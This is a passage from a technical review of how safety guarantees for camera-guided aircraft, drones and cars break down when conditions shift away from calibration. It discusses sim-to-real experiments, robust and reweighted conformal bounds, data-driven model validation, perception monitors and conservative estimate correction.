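Only 55.2 per cent of the runs passed. Nearly all the late-morning runs did, but in the early morning the aircraft consistently failed to follow the centreline. The effect of cloud also depended on the time of day. Dark stratus made performance much worse at 8 am but better at 2 pm, when it hid the aircraft's shadow. A team that calibrated under clear skies therefore could not have relied on how bad the weather looked to predict which other conditions would be worst.

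Performance was similar along the whole runway except at the intersection, between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres, where the aircraft veered off completely. A smoothness assumption rules out this kind of abrupt change.

When the team trained a new network on the same number of images, drawn from the whole range of conditions, the pass rate rose to 82 per cent and no longer depended on the time of day. The failures at the intersection remained. Because the steering law had not changed, the improvement supports the view that gaps in the training images caused the earlier failures.

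### From the simulator to real flight

Newer experiments test the move from simulated to real images. Miao, Yuceel and colleagues (2025), in *Performance-Guided Refinement for Visual Aerial Navigation using Editable Gaussian Splatting*, flew a small quadrotor through rings 78 centimetres wide. They built their simulator from a three-minute video of the room, trained the perception network only on simulated images, and then flew matching courses in simulation and in reality. They also flew each course with a controller that received the true position from a motion-capture system. The table gives the quadrotor's average distance from the ring's centre as it crossed.

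| Course | Controller's input | Simulator (cm) | Real flight (cm) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Steady left turn | True position | 5.8 | 11.6 |
| Steady left turn | Camera | 9.5 | 17.7 |
| Rings alternating left and right | True position | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Rings alternating left and right | Camera | 9.5 | 17.1 |

On the alternating course, the controller given the true position did equally well in both worlds, so the simulated physics was accurate there. The camera-guided controller's error still rose by 80 per cent. On the left turn, both controllers' errors roughly doubled, and much of the increase probably came from the physics. The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the images, because the two controllers steer by different rules and the camera loop ran only eight times a second. But one of the two main causes of failure was clearly visual, because the network sometimes mistook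 a ladder in the background for a ring.

The quadrotor still passed 59 of the 60 rings on these two courses. The distance nearly doubled, but this caused few failures because a crossing counted as successful up to 30 centimetres from the centre. An error bound computed in the simulator could have failed to hold in many of those flights without any collision.

The same paper reports a starker result from simulation, where the team retrained a controller from earlier work on one course for a fixed-wing aircraft. The controller passed every gate on that course but none on a second course until the team trained it there, after which it passed them all. When the team deleted the gates, the controller kept flying its memorised route, so it had apparently learned to navigate by the background.

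Miao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *FalconWing*, landed a 150-gram model aircraft indoors by camera. They flew ten real landings and replayed each one in a simulator from the same estimated starting position. All ten simulated landings touched down on the 2-metre-wide runway, but only eight of the real ones did. Both failures began with the nose pointing steeply down and with flicker in the video. Two failures in ten are compatible with a true failure rate from 2.5 to 56 per cent. The paper gives an average sideways error of 41 centimetres for the real landings, but the eight recorded errors average 51, and the lower figure seems to come from dividing their sum by ten. The simulated versions of those eight landings averaged 38.5 centimetres. The arena had no motion capture, so the team could not fly the aircraft using its true state, which would have helped separate errors in the images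 from errors in the motion model.

Some systems tolerate the change well. In *SkyDreamer* (2025), a racing drone's own position estimates transferred to real flight with only a slight offset from motion capture. Its gate detector got worse in poor light, at low contrast and in front of machinery that looked like gates. The developers kept that detector to show that the drone could fly with poor perception. The total variation limit describes the worst that a shift of a given size can do, and many shifts do much less.

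### Field tests in 2026

*Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) describes a cleaner way to separate the causes, using a robot boat that collects floating waste. The team first tests the controller with simulated detections of the waste, both in a simulator and on the real boat. Neither test uses a camera, so any difference between them comes mainly from the boat's motion, actuators and timing. The team then switches to real detections on the water. Comparing the two tests on the real boat would show the additional effect of using real images.

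For cars, *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) covers changes that simulators often omit, including mud on the windscreen, raindrops, sun glare and wet roads. The study includes more than 740 tests and 48 hours of real driving, but only three runs of the full route for each of these natural conditions with each of two driving models. Three runs can expose a severe weakness, but even if all three succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The tests record whether the car completes the route and how steadily it steers, not the perception error needed for a conformal bound or a contract.

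Data for aircraft still cover a narrower range of conditions. *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation* (2026) released a public set of 120 simulated taxi runs in November 2026, all recorded between 9 am and 3 pm. The paper limited the hours deliberately so that researchers can later test their systems in other light and weather. For now, the set excludes the early morning, when TaxiNet failed most consistently.

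## Restoring a guarantee in a new environment

Engineers who want to run a verified vehicle outside its calibration conditions can widen the error bound in advance, test the old model on data from the new environment, or add safeguards that act while the vehicle is moving. Each option requires an extra assumption or extra data.

### Widening the bound in advance

If the total variation distance between the old and new runs is d, coverage falls by at most d. Engineers who need coverage of 1 − α in the new conditions can therefore calibrate for 1 − α + d in the old ones, a method called robust conformal prediction. With n calibration runs, they take the kth smallest score as the bound, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α + d) rounded up.

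With 1,500 runs, α = 0.05 and d = 0.03, k rises from 1,426 to 1,471. The bound is finite only if n is at least 1/(α − d) − 1, which is 49 runs when d is 0.03 and 999 when d is 0.049. If d is 0.05 or more, no number of runs is enough, because a shift that large could cause errors of any size in 5 per cent of the new runs. If the target is one failure in a million runs, the shift must be smaller than one in a million.

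Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, prove a similar result for a large family of other distance measures. The bound that covers every distribution within a chosen distance is again one of the recorded scores, taken at a higher rank that a computer can find quickly. One such measure is the chi-squared divergence, half the average squared difference between 1 and the ratio of new to old probabilities. If it is at most 0.01, a 95 per cent guarantee needs roughly the 97.3 per cent quantile of the old scores. But this divergence is infinite if the new conditions produce errors that were impossible before, as dirt on a lens might. (Their family formally excludes total variation, but the simple argument above covers that case.)

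In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024) assumed engineers have a simulator but no usable equations of motion. They trained a network to predict a whole trajectory from its starting state, computed the network's reachable sets, and enlarged those sets by a robust bound on its prediction error. To imitate a move to the real world, they then increased the random noise in each simulated system. The table shows how often the error bound held in the noisier version.

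| System | Assumed distance | Target coverage | Robust bound | Ordinary bound |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Quadcopter, 1.8 times the noise variance | 0.15 | 80% | 88.6% | 70.9% |
| Quadcopter, 2.2 times the noise variance | 0.25 | 70% | 80.5% | 49.6% |
| Unstable oscillator | 0.225 | 77% | 95.9% | 55.7% |

Only the robust bound met its target, and it did so every time. With either bound, the quadcopter's reachable sets contained all 10,000 test runs, presumably because the sets were already loose. For the oscillator, which amplifies small differences, the sets contained 95.9 per cent of runs with the robust bound and 56.5 per cent with the ordinary one.

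The team compared 300,000 runs from the original and noisier systems to check that each shift was no larger than assumed. This is a reasonable way to test a theorem, but an engineer with that many runs from the new conditions could simply use them to calibrate an ordinary bound.

### Who supplies the distance

The main objection to robust bounds is that they require knowing the size of a shift before measuring it. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) write in *When Environments Shift* that without prior knowledge "it is not possible to know the distribution shift". *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* assumes a limit on the distance between whole trajectories.

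Cauchois and colleagues try to infer a suitable distance from the old data. They search for groups of examples with unusually large errors, such as those with high or low values of some measured quantity, and choose a distance that would give enough coverage within those groups. They tested this on image classifiers, using new versions of two standard test sets that were collected by carefully repeating the original procedure. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 88 per cent of the new CIFAR-10 images instead of 95, and 80 per cent of the new ImageNet images instead of 90. The robust method improved coverage with each of three ways of choosing the distance, and its prediction sets were not much larger.

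This is encouraging for shifts that resemble variation already in the old data, but much less so for a vehicle moving from afternoon to dawn, because the afternoon recordings contain no dawn images. Cauchois and colleagues call the right level of robustness perhaps the most glaring open question.

Whether engineers can restore a bound also depends on how they measure the distance between the old and new distributions. In the dirty-lens example, every error in the 500 runs grew by 0.1, which gave a total variation distance of 0.25 and ruled out any finite 95 per cent bound. But if the engineers know that no error has grown by more than 0.1, they can add 0.1 to the old bound of 0.38. The new bound of 0.48 covers exactly 95 per cent of the runs. This argument uses the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which is the largest amount by which any score has to move to turn the old distribution into the new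 one.

Widening an error bound can make it true again without restoring safety. In the one-variable loop, a bias of 0.3 raises the largest error from 0.4 to 0.7. An analysis with the new bound gives a reachable set from −0.7 to 0.7. This set contains every biased run, but it violates the requirement that |x| stay below 0.6, so the safety proof correctly fails.

Rahaman and colleagues reduce the margin by generating calibration data for the current conditions. They assume that the environment varies with something the vehicle can observe, such as traffic density or visibility. A generative model learns how prediction errors depend on this quantity. While driving, the vehicle measures the quantity, uses the model to generate prediction errors for the measured value, computes a bound from them, and adds a margin for the model's inaccuracy.

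The experiment concerns forecasts of other vehicles' movements rather than camera estimates. A simulated car shares a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles, and the observed quantity is the obstacles' sideways speed. The team trained the generative model on five environments and tested it on those and five others. With the extra margin, coverage met the 90 per cent target in all ten environments and collisions were very rare. Without the margin, the car sometimes crashed when it planned its route only once, at the start. Replanning at every step prevented many of these crashes, even where coverage was poor.

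Four of the five new environments lay between ones the model had learned from, and predicting those is easier than predicting conditions outside the known range. When Rahaman and colleagues have no data for a condition, they estimate the margin from the nearest conditions that have data. For a camera, the observed quantity might be the sun's altitude. This would not help with a wet runway if all the recordings were of dry runways.

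The margin is easier to calculate when the shift comes from a new controller. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* derives the margin from how sensitive the vehicle's trajectory is to a change in the controller. It then uses the margin to limit how much each update may increase the error in a learned model of the vehicle's motion. To calculate a margin for camera perception in the same way, engineers would also need to know how quickly perception errors change from place to place.

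### Reweighting the old runs

Sometimes the new environment contains the same conditions as the old one in different proportions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 calibration runs were foggy, and every foggy run had larger errors than any clear one. The ordinary 95 per cent bound then holds in all the clear runs and about half of the foggy ones. At an airport where half the runs are foggy, it would hold in only about 75 per cent of runs.

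Engineers can restore the 95 per cent coverage by weighting each calibration run by its probability in the new environment divided by its probability in the old one. Each foggy run gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each clear run gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The weighted 95 per cent bound holds in about 90 per cent of foggy runs, which brings total coverage back to 95 per cent.

Tibshirani and colleagues introduced this method in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). The mix of inputs may change, but the distribution of outcomes for a given input must stay the same, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. In the example, fog at the new airport must cause the same distribution of errors as fog at the old one. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) treats changes in the inputs and changes in the outcomes separately, which gives tighter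 bounds than a single worst-case margin for both.

Calculating the weights from the images would require their probability densities, and Cauchois and colleagues consider this "likely impossible in high-dimensional scenarios". Calculating them from a weather log is easy but misses every difference that the log doesn't record. If the calibration set contains no foggy images, reweighting can't make it represent foggy conditions.

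Large weights also make the guarantee for a particular calibration set less reliable, because a few runs determine the bound. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the weight is about 21 for a small group and about 1 for everything else. In a guarantee that scales with the largest weight, 2,100 calibration examples count as only 100.

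### Testing the old model on new data

Peper and colleagues collect new data to check whether their interval model from the old environment also describes the new one. For each tile of the state space, they start with a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. Here each list gives the probabilities of the possible estimates, and all lists start out equally likely. With each new estimate, they update the distribution to give more weight to lists that make that estimate more likely. The result is called the posterior. The tile's score is the posterior probability that every value in the list lies inside its old interval.

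Suppose the old interval for a detector's rate of missing obstacles runs from 5 to 15 per cent. If the detector misses the obstacle in 10 of 100 new frames, the score is about 0.89. If it misses 20 of 100, the score is about 0.07. But if it misses 1 of only 10, the score is 0.41, even though the measured rate is in the middle of the interval. A low score can therefore mean that the environment has changed or that there are too few data.

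In the waypoint task, the team recorded 1,000 runs in each environment and took the median score over the tiles. Four sets of runs from the original environment scored between 0.65 and 0.78, and all ten shifted environments scored 0. Any threshold between 0 and 0.65 would have separated the original environment from the shifted ones.

The test was easy because the team counted an environment as shifted only if its measured success rate was clearly outside the range that the model checker had calculated. In all ten shifted environments, the success rate had fallen to about half or less, so counting failures would also have detected the change. A more sensitive test would be most useful for offsets between 0 and 2.45, but the team left these out as inconclusive, and the paper gives no scores for them.

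The right threshold also depends on the model's settings. In a separate comparison of tile sizes, apparently without any shift, scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.46, so a threshold of 0.5 would have rejected the original environment. Wider intervals raise the score but give the model checker more freedom to construct failures, which lowers the verified safety. In Mountain Car, where the estimates do come from images, the team reports scores only for the original level of noise.

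### What the second theorem requires

Peper and colleagues' second theorem combines this test with the earlier proof. Suppose the old model contains the new system's behaviour with probability at least 1 − γ, and every behaviour in the model is safe with probability at least 1 − β. Then, with probability at least 1 − γ, the new system is safe with probability at least 1 − β. Here 1 − γ is a degree of belief calculated from the data and the starting distribution, not how often the method would be right over repeated datasets.

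The paper states the theorem for the most conservative way of combining the tiles' scores, which is to take the lowest. The experiments use the median instead, because a tile with little data can have a very low score even when nothing has changed. The median is a reasonable warning signal, but the theorem does not cover it. If glare affected a third of the tiles, the median could stay high while the model was badly wrong in every affected tile.

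Even the lowest score is not enough to restore the guarantee, because the model contains the new system only if the probabilities in all the relevant tiles are inside their intervals. The method updates each tile separately, so this joint probability is the product of the scores. With 576 tiles that each score 0.99, the product is about 0.003. Reaching 0.95 would require a score of about 0.9999 in every tile. The theorem is still correct if engineers calculate the joint probability, but the published scores of 0.65 to 0.78 do not support a safety claim about the new environment.

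### When to compute a new bound instead

The 1,000 runs in each validation set include the true state at every step. With that much data, engineers could calibrate a new error bound and repeat the safety analysis. This is usually the better use of the data, because it gives a guarantee for the new environment whether or not that environment resembles the old one.

Repeating the analysis can take days of computing, so engineers can first test the old error bound directly. If 59 new runs all stay within it, they can be 95 per cent confident that it holds for at least 95 per cent of runs in the new environment, by the same calculation as for runs without a crash. The old proof then still applies, and they don't have to estimate a distance or score individual tiles.

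This test works best if the original bound was looser than necessary. A bound with 99 per cent coverage passes all 59 runs only about 55 per cent of the time, while one with 99.9 per cent coverage passes about 94 per cent of the time. Initially verifying the vehicle with a larger error bound than necessary can therefore be worthwhile, if the proof still succeeds.

Tile-by-tile validation has an advantage when complete runs would be dangerous, because it can use estimates recorded state by state. Engineers could also compute new intervals from these recordings, so keeping the old ones makes sense mainly when there are enough data to confirm them but repeating the model checking would take too long.

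### Monitors that flag unfamiliar images

All of these methods assume that the engineers know where the vehicle is about to drive. A run-time monitor can respond to changes that nobody anticipated. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, review monitors that examine the image, the network's internal activity or its output. They stress that a monitor must both detect a problem and trigger an action that keeps the vehicle safe.

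Many monitors flag images that differ from the training data. Ferreira and colleagues point out that an image's unfamiliarity does not reliably show whether it is dangerous, so they recommend judging a monitor by how well it detects wrong predictions. On Boeing's TaxiNet, for example, a monitor that flagged any unusual mark on the runway could stop the aircraft for harmless tyre marks and still miss the aircraft's own shadow, which disrupted its steering.

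The monitor's errors have to enter the safety claim. In the earlier example with fog in one run in ten, the error bound failed in every foggy run and in 5 per cent of clear ones, or 14.5 per cent of all runs. Now suppose a monitor triggers in time in 90 per cent of foggy runs and gives a false alarm in 3 per cent of clear ones, and the emergency stop fails in 2 per cent of the runs where it is used. The possible failures are:

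- clear runs in which the bound fails: 4.5 per cent
- foggy runs that the monitor misses: 1 per cent
- runs in which the emergency stop fails: about 0.2 per cent

The total is about 5.7 per cent, much better than 14.5 but still above the original 5 per cent.

The 90 per cent detection rate is the hardest figure to defend because it depends on images from the new conditions. Engineers can set the false-alarm rate using the old data alone, for example by flagging any run that looks stranger than 97 per cent of the calibration runs. But a monitor that catches 90 per cent of foggy runs may catch far fewer with mud on the lens, and engineers have no test data for conditions they did not anticipate. The detection rate must also be measured over whole runs, with a late alarm counted as a miss.

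A safe fallback must exist when the monitor triggers. A taxiing aircraft can brake, but one moving at 5 metres per second and decelerating at 2 metres per second squared needs 6.25 metres to stop. If it points 10 degrees outwards, it moves about 1.1 metres sideways while stopping, so an aircraft a metre from the runway's edge would leave the runway even if the alarm came immediately. A landing aircraft can climb away, but a small drone between obstacles may have no safe place to stop.

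The fallback should also not depend on whatever has failed, as a braking system would if it used the same camera to decide when the road is clear. Ferreira and colleagues mention backup sensors for hardware faults, and software that removes noise from degraded images. For an object outside the categories the network was trained on, they advise against any recovery that relies on better output from the network.

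### Correcting the estimate while driving

Miao and colleagues keep a simulated car moving by replacing a doubtful estimate with a more cautious one. They use a perception contract in reverse to find the states that could have produced the current estimate, and the controller acts as if the car were in the most dangerous of them. If the car ahead could be anywhere from 10 to 20 metres away, the controller brakes as if it were 10 metres away.

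The team recorded 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates in 20 kinds of weather to learn which states are possible for each estimate. They trained a Bayesian neural network on these pairs. Its weights are random, so running it many times on the same estimate gives a range of possible states. A risk function ranks these states by how close the vehicle is to colliding, leaving the lane or facing across it.

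Their theorem says that the car stays safe if three conditions hold:

1. The controller is safe when perception is perfect.
2. The set of possible states always contains the true one.
3. Any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

The third condition makes sense for braking, since braking hard enough for a nearby car is also enough for a distant one. It can fail for steering, because a car near the left edge of its lane and one near the right edge may be equally at risk but need to turn in opposite directions.

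In such a case, the correction can make a safe loop unsafe. Suppose that in the one-variable loop |x| must stay below 1, the estimate's error is at most 0.8, and the true state is −0.8. If the estimate is 0, the ordinary controller does nothing and x stays at −0.8. The corrected controller considers every state from −0.8 to 0.8. The two ends are equally risky, so it may choose 0.8, subtract 0.4 and move x to −1.2. Miao and colleagues chose their risk function's weights by trial to satisfy the third condition, which gives weaker support than a proof would.

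The test used a car that had to keep its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead. The 54 scenarios combined three tracks, three steering controllers and six kinds of weather. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54. With the camera's uncorrected estimates, it was safe in the nine clear-weather scenarios but failed in all 45 with rain or fog. Correcting the estimates kept it safe in clear weather and made it safe in 33 of the 45 other scenarios. Those 33 runs took on average 2.8 per cent longer than runs with perfect perception, so the car did not achieve safety by stopping.

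This is a large improvement, although the paper reports only one outcome for each scenario, and repeated runs might give different results. The number of remaining failures did not rise steadily as the weather worsened. From the heaviest rain and fog to the lightest, the corrected car failed in 4, 1, 4, 3 and 0 of the nine scenarios at each level.

The theorem's second condition did not hold in any of the 12 failures. This could happen more often in weather unlike the 20 recorded kinds, because the sets come from old data too. Before relying on the correction in a new environment, engineers would have to record true states there and check that the sets contain them.
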